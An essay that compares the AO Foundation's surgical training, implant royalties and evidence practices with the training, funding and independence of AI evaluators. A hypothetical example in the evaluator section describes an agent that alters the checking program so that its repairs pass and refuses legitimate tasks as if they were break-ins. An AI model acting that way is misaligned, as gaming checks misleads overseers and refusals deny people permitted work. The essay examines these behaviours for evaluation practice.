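Some courses have used proper tests. Graves, Paryavi and colleagues (2020), in *Treating the Orthopaedic Trauma Knowledge Gap*, gave 2,149 learners at 18 American and Canadian courses the same kind of 20-question test before and after. A topic counted as a deficiency if learners got under 60 percent right beforehand, and as a remaining gap if they got under 75 percent afterwards. Testing knowledge is better than asking people how they feel. But the study had no comparison group, and it tested learners at the end of a course, when they remember most. It also could not show whether their surgical technique improved.

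To measure that, someone has to define a good operation. In 2018 the AO did this for one common injury, an unstable hip fracture just below the neck of the thigh bone, which surgeons fix with a nail down the bone and a screw up into its head. Kojima, Graves and colleagues (2018), in *AO international consensus panel for metrics on a closed reduction and fixation*, began with six people: four surgeons, one of them also a scientist, an education expert and a behavioural scientist. They split the operation into phases and steps and listed the errors a surgeon could make. Some they marked as sentinel errors, meaning serious ones that could endanger the result on their own. They then took the list to 32 senior surgeons from 18 countries, who criticised and changed it until they agreed:

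| | First draft | Agreed list |
|---|---|---|
| Phases | 14 | 15 |
| Steps | 62 | 75 |
| Errors | 84 | 88 |
| Sentinel errors | 20 | 28 |

The panel mostly added items, raising the number of sentinel errors by 40 percent. Evidently, a list written by a few experts can leave out mistakes that a wider group considers serious.

The AO then paid for a study of whether the list could be used to tell good surgeons from poor ones. Researchers filmed real operations in five hospitals, and experienced surgeons scored the films without knowing who was operating. AO Foundation's *New AO-funded study lays foundation for standardization of intraoperative teaching and assessment* reports that it could, although in the detailed results the 10 novices and 14 experienced surgeons did not differ significantly in steps completed or errors made. The scorers agreed with one another almost perfectly.

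Clear differences appeared only after the researchers split each group at its median number of errors. The better half of the experienced surgeons made far fewer errors than the worse half of the novices, but almost any two groups would differ if compared that way. Some experienced surgeons made as many errors as the weakest novices. Years of practice may be a poor guide to skill, or the list may miss what experienced surgeons do better. The researchers can't tell which from the films alone. They would need to know how the patients recovered.

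A list like this can also set a pass mark for training. In proficiency-based progression, trainees practise until they reach a standard taken from experts' performance, whereas ordinary courses end when the time runs out. Mazzone, Puliatti and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis on the Impact of Proficiency-based Progression Simulation*, pooled randomised studies of the method across several kinds of procedure. Trainees who had to reach a standard made 60 percent fewer errors, took 15 percent less time and completed 47 percent more steps than other trainees. One of the researchers, Anthony Gallagher, also worked on the AO's hip-fracture list, so the evidence comes partly from people who promote the method.

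*From simulator to patient* (2026) reports on early-career doctors putting heart devices into their first routine patients. Those who had trained to a standard deviated from the best technique 5.8 percent of the time, against 14.4 percent for those who had done ordinary simulator training. That is encouraging, but the operation is different from fracture surgery, and fewer deviations do not prove that patients did better. *Proficiency-based simulation training in healthcare* (2026) repeats an old criticism of simulator training in general, that too little evidence connects it to what doctors later do or how patients fare.

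The evidence that the AO's own courses work is weaker than the evidence for training to a standard. None of these studies compared patients of surgeons who had taken an AO course with patients of surgeons who had not. The AO's hip-fracture work is part of a project that aims to reduce deaths and complications, so such a comparison may come roughly sixty years after the first course.

### What AI evaluators learn by doing

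Much of an AI evaluator's work is also practical. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 20 faulty websites to repair, and the software reports 8 successes, a score of 40 percent. The evaluator then reads the transcripts, which record everything the agent wrote and did.

In 4 of the failures, the test environment returned an error to every command, so the agent could not have succeeded. In 5, the agent mistook the job for a break-in and refused it. Only 3 were cases where the agent looked for the fault and failed to find it. The evaluator also reads the successes, and finds that in 2 of them the agent had changed the program that checks the repair so that it would pass anything.

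Without the 4 broken tasks, the agent has 6 genuine successes in 16, or 38 percent. If clearer instructions had led it to attempt the 5 tasks it refused, and it had completed them all, it would have 11 in 16, or 69 percent. The original 40 percent looks accurate only because the errors happened to cancel out, and it would have badly misled an evaluator who wanted to know what the agent could do at its best.

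The written advice to check the logs is correct, but it does not teach evaluators to recognise a refusal that looks like incompetence or to suspect a success that came too quickly. They probably learn this as surgeons learn to tighten screws, by looking at many cases with someone more experienced. They probably learn elicitation the same way, including how to judge after a failure whether to rewrite the instructions, give the model another tool or accept that it cannot do the task.

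Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems and the companies behind them can be trusted. It includes evaluations and audits of a company's procedures. The interviewees named three kinds of knowledge the work requires: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. Few people have all three, so most interviewees wanted teams of specialists who could explain their work to one another. For example, a lawyer may need to explain a rule against discrimination to a statistician, who knows how to measure whether a system follows it.

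They also warned that skills become outdated quickly. People who test systems such as chatbots need to know how to write and vary instructions, because a change of spelling can alter the answer. But one interviewee called these practices and those for testing agents "80% non-overlapping". An evaluator who learned to test chatbots in 2023 has already had to learn a good deal more, whereas a surgeon who learned to use a lag screw in 1960 could still use one twenty years later.

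### Playbooks and certificates

In 2026 much of the help for new evaluators is written guidance. In Seoul, AISI presented a newly released Engineering Playbook. Judging by their form, the playbook and the international network's guidance are more like the AO's manual than its course, because a reader can follow the advice badly and never find out.

Several organisations offer courses with certificates. Groves and colleagues mention four:

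- BABL AI and ForHumanity each train AI auditors and certify them on their own programmes, so the two certificates need not mean the same thing.
- The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors offers training and a code of conduct.
- The International Association of Privacy Professionals has a course and certificate in AI governance, which grew out of its training for privacy officers. It suits people who manage AI inside a company better than people who test models.

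Auditors and managers need to know the law and a company's procedures, which a written exam can test reasonably well. But a written exam is a poor way to find out whether someone can spot a broken test by reading through many transcripts.

The argument for certificates is that customers, such as hospitals, lack the expertise to judge evaluators themselves. A trusted certificate would help them choose and would keep out some incompetent firms, and it might help small new firms compete with famous ones. Nearly all the interviewees wanted some form of certification or accreditation. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, so that companies would know they would be checked.

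They disagreed about almost everything else. Many thought their own organisation was the right one to issue certificates. One admitted that some certificates show real ability and others just look nice, and that it is hard to tell which. Another said that many people already doing the work had plenty of expertise and did not need another certificate. If the best evaluators do not bother, a certificate could become a sign that its holder is new. The AO avoided this problem because even a famous chief surgeon needed its instruments. Evaluators cannot copy the purchase rule because anyone can download testing software.

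A general certificate might also make its holder overconfident. Someone trained to test chatbots might approve a system for a hospital without knowing what can go wrong there. If the rules are too demanding, only the largest firms can meet them. One interviewee thought this had already happened with audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which had mostly gone to the four biggest accountancy firms.

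The greatest danger is probably training people to a bad standard. New York City requires independent audits of software that helps employers choose staff. The required measure compares how often the software selects people from different groups, but ignores whether it picks good candidates. An auditor could follow the law and approve a system that chooses at random. Another interviewee complained that a company could meet parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with a tiny effort or an enormous one.

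Some interviewees still thought a poor standard was better than none, because it gets people into the habit of checking. Others feared it would turn checking into a ritual. I think the second group has the better case on certificates, because people tend to believe them. In a British survey, 53 percent of respondents wrongly thought companies had to have AI tools certified before selling them.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, so that a certificate shows what its holder can do. They want governments to issue the certificates or approve the bodies that do, and regulators may have to punish misconduct. These proposals are sensible, but a technical track still needs a way to measure practical skill, and the AO took almost sixty years to start developing one.

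### A course with a score

Evaluators could build the measurement in from the start. A hands-on course like the one in Davos might have four exercises, each with a result the teachers know in advance.

1. **Repair a broken test.** Trainees receive a small evaluation with hidden faults, such as a wrong answer in the key or a missing file. They find and fix the faults, then run the test on a model whose correct score the teachers know.
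2. **Read transcripts.** Trainees look through 100 saved transcripts, in which a panel of experts has agreed that 10 failures were the test's fault. They mark the ones they think are faulty.
3. **Elicit.** Trainees start with a model that does badly on simple instructions and improve its performance, using one set of questions for tuning and a fresh set for the score.
4. **Repeat someone else's test.** Trainees reproduce a partner's score from the partner's records. If they cannot, both go back and find out why.

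In the second exercise, a trainee who marks 12 transcripts and is right about 8 has found 8 of the 10 faults and raised 4 false alarms. The course should count both, or trainees could pass by marking every transcript.

The third exercise needs more care. If the model scores 30 percent with simple instructions, 62 percent after experts have worked on it, and 54 percent after a trainee has, the trainee has closed 24 of the 32 points, or three-quarters of the gap. But with 200 questions in the final test, the 54 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the trainee may have closed anything from about half the gap to nearly all of it. With 800 questions, the margin halves and the range narrows to roughly 64 to 86 percent of the gap. A course that uses 200 questions and sets its pass mark at 75 percent of the gap would fail some good trainees and pass some poor ones by luck.

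The teachers would also need a list of serious errors, as the AO's panel did. It should include tuning the instructions on the questions reserved for the final score and reporting that a model failed when the test was broken. A few evaluators could draft the list, and a larger group from different countries could criticize it. Surgeons keep extending this method to new operations. For *Assessment of technical competence in anterolateral buttress plate fixation of tibial plateau*, researchers invited 355 experts, mostly through the AO's list of teachers, to say what mattered in plating one kind of shin fracture and which errors trainees usually made. In *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* (2026), a computer scored wrist operations on 32 measures that a similar panel had defined.

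The course should score the finished work as well as the technique. Anderson, Long and colleagues (2015), in *Objective Structured Assessments of Technical Skills (OSATS) Does Not Assess the Quality*, found that a widely used scale, on which experts rate a surgeon's technique, poorly measured the quality of the repair. An evaluator could likewise follow every step on a list and still produce a wrong score, so the exercises need known answers.

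Experienced evaluators would do the exercises first, and their results would set the pass mark. Trainees who missed it would try again with new transcripts and questions. The first two exercises need little or no computing power because they use saved transcripts and a small test, so institutes that cannot afford to run large models could still train people to find faults in other institutes' tests.

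Before anyone sold a certificate, the organisers could test whether the course worked. They might randomly assign 30 of 60 new evaluators to the course and have the other 30 spend the same number of hours reading the guidance. A month later, both groups would receive an unfamiliar evaluation with ten hidden faults, and markers who did not know who had taken the course would count the faults each person found. This would cost far less than a surgical trial and put no patients at risk.

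Certificates would also need an expiry date. Toxicologists in Britain renew their registration every five years, but an exercise based on transcripts from one year's AI agents could be out of date by the next. The certificate should at least state which version of the exercises its holder passed.

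## Who paid, and how independent the judges were

The AO paid for its courses, laboratory and case records with money from the implants it taught surgeons to use. Its members decided which plates and screws were good enough to sell, and the AO earned more when those products sold well. Many AI evaluators are in a similar position, because they rely on money, model access, or both from the companies whose models they test.

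### How a plate paid for a course

In 1960 the AO's founders set up a company, Synthes AG Chur, which they owned themselves. The money then moved in a loop:

1. AO surgeons designed an implant, and the AO Technical Commission approved it.
2. Synthes AG Chur held the rights to the design and licensed Mathys and Straumann to make and sell it.
3. The manufacturers paid royalties, which rose with sales.
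4. The royalties paid for the AO's research, documentation and courses.
5. Surgeons left the courses able to use the implant, and their hospitals ordered it.

The AO's product range grew from about 200 items in 1961 to more than 1,200 in the early 1980s. Its royalties rose from 14 million Swiss francs in 1986 to 84.1 million in 2004, or about 10 percent a year. The standard account of this money is *Leading a Surgical Revolution* (2019) by Jeannet, a retired business professor who admires the AO and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much it earned from implants.

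In its history of the instrument set, the AO Foundation argues that Synthes AG Chur kept an "ethical distance" between surgeons and manufacturing. The claim has some merit. A surgeon who owns the patent on a plate earns money by choosing it over plaster. Under the founders' arrangement, the royalties funded the AO's shared work, so a surgeon did not earn more by operating on a particular patient. The manufacturers also could not decide what the courses taught.

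But the same small group owned the company, voted on the products and taught the courses. A surgeon whose laboratory or fellowship depends on royalties has a reason to think well of plates, even without being paid personally.

Some of the AO's own leaders came to share this worry. A few thought its products were being over-marketed, and others thought surgeons should not profit from devices they put into their own patients. The AO was also losing bargaining power. In the late 1980s three companies made its implants: Mathys, the Straumann family's Stratec, and Synthes in the United States. Synthes bought Stratec in 1999 and Mathys in 2003, which left the AO with a single manufacturer.

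In 2006 the AO sold that manufacturer the Synthes brand, its patents and the rights to its products for one billion Swiss francs. The manufacturer also agreed to pay 50.7 million francs a year. In return, the AO agreed to run a number of courses that used only products from the AO instrument set, which the manufacturer now owned.

The yearly fee was 33.4 million francs below the royalties of 2004. To make up the difference without spending the billion, the AO needed to earn about 3.3 percent a year on it, which was a realistic target. The AO gave up the growth in royalties, but its income no longer depended directly on sales. Under royalties, a trial showing that plaster worked just as well as surgery for a common fracture would have cost the AO money. A fixed fee removed most of the financial incentive to avoid such a finding.

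The promise about the courses preserved some of it. A surgeon who has practised for several days with one company's screws will probably order them, so the manufacturer was paying partly for future customers. The AO also now depended on one large payer, which could ask for different terms when they renegotiated.

Johnson & Johnson, an American healthcare company, bought Synthes, the AO's commercial partner, for $21 billion in 2012, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. It combined Synthes with its own orthopaedics business as DePuy Synthes. In October 2025 Johnson & Johnson (2025) announced that it would separate the business again, and the plan is on track for mid-2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *J&J beats earnings estimates, eyes mid-2027 hip and knee unit spinoff* (2026). Johnson & Johnson is leaning towards spinning off DePuy Synthes as an independent company, but the investment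 firm Apollo has reportedly discussed buying it for close to $20 billion. Either way, DePuy Synthes will have new owners, who may value surgeon training differently.

### The bone cement case

While the AO was still collecting royalties, its American manufacturer, Synthes, was using surgeon training to sell a product illegally. Prosecutors charged Synthes, its subsidiary Norian and four executives, but not the AO.

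Norian made a cement for filling gaps in broken bones. In December 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for gaps that do not affect the bone's stability. Synthes wanted surgeons to use it in vertebroplasty, an operation to treat crushed vertebrae, which are a common and painful injury in old people. The surgeon injects cement into the vertebra, where it hardens and supports the spine. Many blood vessels run near the vertebrae, and cement that leaks into a vein can travel to the lungs and kill the patient.

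To test this use legally, the company needed the FDA's permission and the approval of review boards that protect patients in trials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Medical Device Maker Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2010), it instead ran a "test market" in which it taught selected surgeons the operation, supplied the cement and collected their results. Prosecutors said it wanted to beat its competitors and produce published studies that would persuade other surgeons.

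*Richard E. Bohner v. The Inspector General* (HHS Departmental Appeals Board, 2014), a US health department ruling on one of the executives, describes repeated warnings to the company. An employee responsible for regulation wrote in August 2000 that the company could not promote the cement for the spine. In spring 2002, researchers working for Synthes gave a pig a small dose of the cement, and a massive clot formed within a minute. That June, a surgeon advising the company wrote that the plan would "amount to human experimentation".

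The company went ahead, starting with two sites in September 2002 and planning to add eight in August 2003 and eight more a month later. In its marketing plan, it predicted after-tax profits of 35 times the cost of the raw materials. In December 2002 the FDA approved a new version of the cement, but only with a label warning that it was not for these spinal fractures. Between August 2003 and January 2004 the company trained about 52 spine surgeons in that use. It had also enlisted surgeons from its earlier sessions to teach others.

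Three patients died during these operations, in January 2003, September 2003 and January 2004. Nobody carried out an autopsy on the first two, so their causes of death are uncertain. After the third death the company cancelled its remaining training sessions, but it did not recall the cement, and its letter to the surgeons left out the deaths. Employees then misled an FDA inspector.

Norian agreed to plead guilty and pay $22.5 million. Synthes agreed to plead guilty, pay $669,800 and sell Norian's assets. Both payments were the most the law allowed. U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011) reports that two executives were sentenced to nine months and a third to five. Richard Bohner, the subject of the health department's ruling, was later sentenced to eight months. All four also paid a $100,000 fine.

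The test market followed the same steps as the AO's careful release of the dynamic compression plate, starting with a few chosen hospitals, gathering reports from them and then widening. But a staged release protects patients only if somebody is willing to stop it. At a safety meeting in July 2003, the managers considered cancelling the project as "too unsafe" but decided to gather more cases to estimate the risk better. That meant using more patients to measure a danger that the company's own researchers had already found alarming.

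The case also shows why training sells products so effectively. A surgeon who attends a session learns a new operation with one company's product. Some of those surgeons then teach colleagues, who are more likely to trust another surgeon than a salesperson. The trained surgeons also supply the evidence, by telling the company how their operations went. One surgeon whose patient died complained that a sales consultant had pushed the cement and been unclear about its legal status.

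The AO's courses were better protected because their teachers were volunteer surgeons with reputations of their own. But the surgeons in the test market were real surgeons too, and many probably thought they were receiving ordinary professional training.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but an evaluator needs the developer's help to test a model before its release or with its safeguards removed. The developer can therefore put pressure even on an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can refuse to help next time.

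METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has had unusually deep access to AI companies' models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes.

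In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
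| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | Can require narrow redactions, but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

Redactions are sometimes necessary, since a report might otherwise explain how to get round a safeguard. But a reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a password or the most worrying finding. METR sensibly addresses this in its early 2026 report by stating that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to the report's conclusions.

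METR did something similar when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that the public version left out, saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It then tried to mark each place where private evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers would know where they still have to trust METR.

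Delaying a report can do more damage than redacting it. If an evaluator finds a serious fault and its report comes out two months after the model, customers will have made their decisions without it. An agreed scope can also leave out the most important question, and the report may look complete to readers who do not know what the evaluator was forbidden to examine.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners are more independent. They work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. METR still openly criticized Anthropic's claims about misalignment in an October 2026 review, and working inside two rival companies probably makes it less dependent on either. But these arrangements are new, and the hard test will come when an evaluator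 wants to publish something that could delay a profitable model.

### What developers want from outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced models, set out its members' approach in August 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for an outside tester:

- **Checking the developer's work.** The tester reruns some of its tests, or examines whether they measure the right thing and support its conclusions.
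- **Testing the model independently.** The tester chooses its own methods, which may include trying to break the safeguards.
- **Lending expertise.** A specialist in biological weapons, for example, helps design a test that the developer could not design alone.

All three are useful, but a specialist who helps design the developer's test should not later certify that the test was good. The AO had this problem when the designers of its implants sat on the committee that approved them.

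The Forum wants outside testers to complement internal teams, which know the models better, and not replace them. It also wants testers to receive only the information they need, and to prove first that they can keep it safe. Developers have good reason for this, because someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, could run it without the company's safeguards.

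But the developer usually decides what the minimum is. Suppose a programming mistake has switched off a company's filter for dangerous questions in one language. A tester who receives only the design documents may conclude that the filter covers everything it should. The Forum acknowledges that documents describe the intended design and may not match what is running. It also notes that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact instructions, which are often hard to get. When a tester has less access, its verdict depends more on the developer's own description.

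The Forum also concedes that few organisations can do this work well and that the field needs a sustainable way to pay for it, but it does not say who should pay.

### Rules that evaluators do not have

In July 2026 Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reported that AI evaluators lack most of the rules other inspectors work under. Fathom, which wants to build an independent AI assurance industry, interviewed people who run or work for AI testing firms. These people would gain from more demand for testing, so their enthusiasm for new institutions is less convincing than their complaints about their own trade.

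AI evaluators have no equivalent of the rule that bars financial auditors from auditing a company in which they have a stake. Auditors who break that rule can lose their careers, while many AI evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might test. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said there would always be a perception of lost impartiality in a "pay-for-play business". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, called purely independent evaluation "nearly impossible" at present.

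Chowdhury also works with every client to define what a good result would be, because few agreed standards exist. This is sensible for an unusual product, since a carmaker knows more than an outsider about how drivers use its navigation system, but it also means that the company paying for the evaluation helps set the pass mark. An evaluator could reduce this risk by fixing the criteria in writing before testing and publishing them with the result.

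The field also lacks accreditation. Unlike a certificate, which covers one person, accreditation covers a whole firm. A separate body checks whether the testing firm is competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build this first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". At the moment, large companies looking for a tester tend to call one of a few famous names. But the accreditor needs money too, and if it comes from the testing firms, the accreditor has the same kind of conflict of interest as they do.

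Liability is even less settled. Suppose an evaluator approves a system that handles insurance claims, and the system then wrongly rejects thousands of them. The customers might sue the insurer that used it, the company that built it or the evaluator that passed it, and nobody knows how a court would divide the blame. Fathom reports that this uncertainty discourages evaluators from entering the field and gives insurers little basis for covering them. It also stops companies that use AI from relying on an evaluation to defend themselves in court.

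Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators, which makes sense for a researcher whom a company might sue over an unwelcome report. But protecting evaluators from all liability would be a mistake, since the threat of a lawsuit gives a paid evaluator one of its few financial reasons to be strict. A reasonable rule would protect honest findings and careful methods, and leave evaluators liable if they claimed to have run tests they skipped.

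### Three ways to pay

**Developer fees** are the easiest to arrange, since the company that wants the test pays for it. Funding grows with demand, and evaluators can hire good people. But a client that dislikes a harsh report can take its fees to a more lenient rival. Company auditors face the same pressure, but they have licences and detailed independence rules, and Congress created a public board to oversee them after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Evaluators paid by fees would need similar protections, and they currently have almost none.

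**A levy or royalty** is closest to the AO's method. Every developer would pay into a common fund, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could not dismiss a strict one. At 0.1 percent of sales, a developer with $10 billion in annual sales would pay $10 million a year whether its models passed or failed.

Because the fund would still grow with the industry, evaluators might hesitate to conclude that a whole class of models was too dangerous to sell, much as the AO's royalties gave it a reason not to find that plaster was good enough. Setting the levy as a fixed sum, like the AO's fee after 2006, would weaken that incentive. The levy would also have to be compulsory. If companies could stop paying, the largest contributors would have as much influence over the fund as a single client has over a private firm. And if developers chose who ran the fund, it would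 do little to separate them from the evaluators.

**Public funding** already supports the government institutes, which have no sales to protect. But a new government can cut their budget or change their priorities, and it may care more about helping its country's AI companies compete than about finding fault with them. Public bodies may also struggle to match developers' salaries, and smaller countries cannot always afford the computing power to run the tests.

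A mixture of funding looks better than any of these sources alone, with a compulsory levy for routine tests and public money for research and for conclusions the whole industry would dislike. Whatever the funding, evaluators would also need a legal right of access, with penalties for companies that refuse it or mislead them. When Norian's managers bypassed the FDA, prosecutors could charge them under existing law, but a developer that turns away an independent evaluator often breaks no law.

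## What evidence the AO had before randomised trials

By the mid-1960s the AO's surgeons had good evidence that a fracture could heal when a plate pressed the broken ends together, and that their patients could start moving their joints soon after the operation. They could also look for infections, broken plates and other failures in their growing collection of records. They did not know whether the same patients would have done as well if someone equally skilled had treated them in plaster, because nobody had compared the two treatments in similar patients.

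### The first patients

A single operation won over Schneider, the first of Müller's Swiss allies. They met on military service in September 1952, when Schneider could not find anyone able to repair the shattered and dislocated shoulder of a woman who weighed 130 kilograms. They operated on her together on a free Saturday, with great success, and Schneider then introduced Müller to other chief surgeons around Bern. According to Heim (2012), in *Geschichte der Entstehung und erste Jahre der Arbeitsgemeinschaft für Osteosynthesefragen 1952–1963*, these surgeons tested Müller's ideas for six years by operating with him, and by 1958 they were completely convinced.

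Their opinion deserves some weight, since they were experienced surgeons and Willenegger was sceptical at first. But they mostly called Müller in for difficult cases, and they were watching an exceptionally good surgeon.

Müller's operations on broken shins in Fribourg were the first proper series. Heim, who worked under Allgöwer in Chur, writes that Müller did 72 operations in Fribourg and documented every one. Müller himself reported 72 excellent results out of 75. The two accounts disagree about what the 72 refers to, which is a reason to be careful with the success rate of 96 percent.

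Complete records were still an improvement on what the pioneers had left. Lambotte described more than 650 patients as individual examples, without statistics. Danis counted only the patients who came back when he called them. Some of the others had probably recovered and saw no point in a check-up, and some may have been unhappy and gone to another surgeon, but Danis could not tell how many there were of each. Böhler avoided this problem because all his patients were insured and he followed every one until they returned to work.

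Even a complete series can be too small to reveal a rare but serious complication. If one operation in a hundred leads to the loss of a leg, a surgeon who does 75 operations has a 47 percent chance of seeing no such case (0.99^75). In 1,000 operations, about ten such cases would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be almost zero. The AO therefore had a good reason to pool its members' patients.

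### Dogs, bones and disability pensions

The founders themselves paid to set up the Davos laboratory. Heim records that each member gave 500 francs, except Müller, Willenegger and Allgöwer, who gave 10,000 each.

One question for the researchers was whether compressed bone healed properly. A broken bone normally grows a callus, a lump of new bone that bridges the gap. Danis's compressed fractures healed without one, and the only visible sign of healing was that the line of the break slowly faded on the X-ray. Danis thought this was quicker and better, but few surgeons believed it. Their doubts were reasonable, because a missing callus could also mean that the bone was not healing.

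In the early 1960s the anatomist Robert Schenk and Willenegger cut dogs' leg bones, held the ends together under compression and later examined the bone under a microscope. New bone had grown straight across the cut. This was strong evidence that bone could heal as Danis had described, but it could not show that a patient would walk sooner or better. A clean cut in a healthy dog is also much easier to treat than a shin crushed by a car.

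The disability figures from the insurer SUVA, by contrast, measured something patients cared about, but they did not show that an operation would have prevented the disability.

A fall in pensions after 1958 would not have proved that surgery was the cause either, because hospital care changed in other ways too. Heim lists innovations that reached hospitals after the war, including antibiotics, transfusions of stored blood, drugs against blood clots and specialist anaesthetists. Some of these would have helped patients in plaster too. A pension also depends on the patient's job, since a stiff ankle may end a roofer's career but barely affect a clerk's.

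Insurance claims could still have provided a useful check. Müller told the Chur meeting in 1958 that his patients would get back to work sooner in many occupations and so cost insurers less. SUVA could have compared claims from AO hospitals with claims for the same fractures elsewhere. This comparison would have been weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it would have included patients the AO had not treated.

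### The Documentation Center

In November 1959 the AO opened its Documentation Center in Davos. The process had four steps:

1. The surgeon described the operation on a coloured code sheet designed by Müller.
2. The surgeon added the results of check-ups at four and twelve months, and sent the sheets to Davos with the X-rays.
3. The staff turned the information into two punch cards, which a machine could sort and count.
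4. One card stayed in Davos and the other went back to the surgeon.

According to the AO Foundation, the Center registered 1,000 cases in its first year and made 10,000 X-ray copies available for study.

The AO's by-laws set common guidelines for these records and required members to let every other member see them. Jeannet (2019), in *Pillar Three*, calls this a far-reaching commitment at a time when surgeons liked to talk about their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Colleagues could therefore look at the X-rays and disagree with a surgeon's verdict.

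The twelve-month check mattered because bone heals slowly and a plate can break long after the patient has gone home. Heim writes that for this reason the first implants were part of a clinical experiment, and that Müller made Mathys agree to supply only the group's own members for three years. With records like these, surgeons could find out how often wounds became infected, whether one design of plate broke more often than another, and which mistakes came before failures.

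The AO kept developing this kind of record. *Methodology of clinical trials focusing on the PC-Fix clinical trials* (2001) describes how AO researchers followed a new plate-like device for long bones between 1993 and 1998. They documented all 1,229 implants before the device went on the market and lost track of very few patients, partly because they linked the paperwork to the replacement of used implants. Monitors also visited the hospitals.

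But the Center collected records only of operations, so it had no patients treated in plaster for comparison. The AO Foundation's *Clinical Evidence* describes the Center's purpose as sharing experience and validating the AO's methods, and the Center was much better suited to the first.

Comparing the AO's surgical results with those of plaster patients at another hospital could easily mislead. In this invented example, surgery and plaster work equally well. Nine in ten patients with simple fractures and half of those with severe fractures recover fully under either treatment. But the surgeons operate mostly on simple fractures because they are reluctant to cut into badly damaged legs.

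| | Surgery: patients | Recovered fully | Plaster: patients | Recovered fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fractures | 80 | 72 | 40 | 36 |
| Severe fractures | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 100 | 66 |

Surgery appears 16 points better only because the surgeons had easier patients. The bias can also make a good operation look poor, because surgeons who operate only after plaster has failed will get the worst fractures.

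Analysing simple and severe fractures separately would remove the problem in this example. Real patients also differ in age, smoking, general health and determination to exercise, and hospital records may not include all of these.

Skill causes a similar problem. Heim calls Willenegger an almost fanatical improver of hygiene in the operating room, and the other leading members also took unusual care. Their results showed what an operation could achieve when the best surgeons performed it. Comparing those results with plaster treatment in an ordinary hospital credits the operation with the surgeons' talent and effort, so the fair comparison was with plaster treatment at Böhler's clinic.

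### Why not run a trial?

Randomised trials already existed when the AO was founded. In 1948 British researchers had published a trial that assigned tuberculosis patients at random to the new drug streptomycin or to ordinary care. Surgeons had several arguments against randomising fracture patients.

The most obvious obstacle to randomised trials was ethical. By 1958 the founders were sure that their operations worked, and a surgeon who expects plaster to cripple a patient cannot easily let chance decide the treatment.

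Surgery is also hard to test the way drugs are tested. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which treatment, but both can see whether a fracture is in a plaster cast. As late as 2012, *Shift Needed in Evidence-Based Medicine*, by Helfet, Suk and two colleagues, called large randomised double-blind trials "almost impossible to conduct in surgery". Two of the four worked for the AO's clinical research division. The paper added that such trials are expensive and that most hospitals lack the training and facilities for them. The AO had worked with about 300 clinics over the previous decade and found that they varied widely in their ability to run a study.

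The treatment also kept changing, so a trial that began with the plates of 1960 might have reported its results just as surgeons were replacing those plates with a better design. Surgeons needed practice too, and an early trial might have measured their inexperience.

These difficulties do not justify doing without trials. A trial can assign patients at random without being double-blind. Random assignment deals with the problem in the table, because chance spreads the severe fractures roughly evenly between the groups. Someone who does not know which treatment a patient had can still measure how far the knee bends, with a sleeve over the leg to hide any scar.

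The ethical objection to randomising patients is weaker than it sounds, because surgeons disagreed about which treatment was better. Böhler's followers were as sure of plaster as the AO was of plates, and both groups included excellent doctors. Nobody could therefore be sure that assigning a patient at random would leave them worse off. Because each treatment had its own experts, a trial could also have avoided the problem of skill by randomly assigning each patient to a team expert in plaster or a team trained by the AO. No surgeon would then have had to use a treatment they disliked or did badly.

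The trial would not have needed to be huge either, and it would have been fairly easy if the benefit was as large as the AO believed. Suppose surgery cut lasting disability after a broken shin from SUVA's 40 percent to 20 percent. A trial with about 80 patients in each group would have had a four in five chance of detecting this, and the Documentation Center registered six times as many patients in its first year. The gap would probably be smaller against very good plaster treatment. Detecting a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent would take about 200 patients in each group, which several hospitals could still have managed together.

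A randomised trial was also easier to run early. As surgeons moved to plates, fewer of them stayed good at treating fractures in plaster, so a fair comparison became harder to arrange.

In 2012 the AO was preparing to extend a programme that used written procedures, courses and site visits to train hospitals in clinical research. Its pilot covered 25 clinics on three continents. The AO had taken the same approach to surgery half a century earlier.

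### A shared name for each fracture

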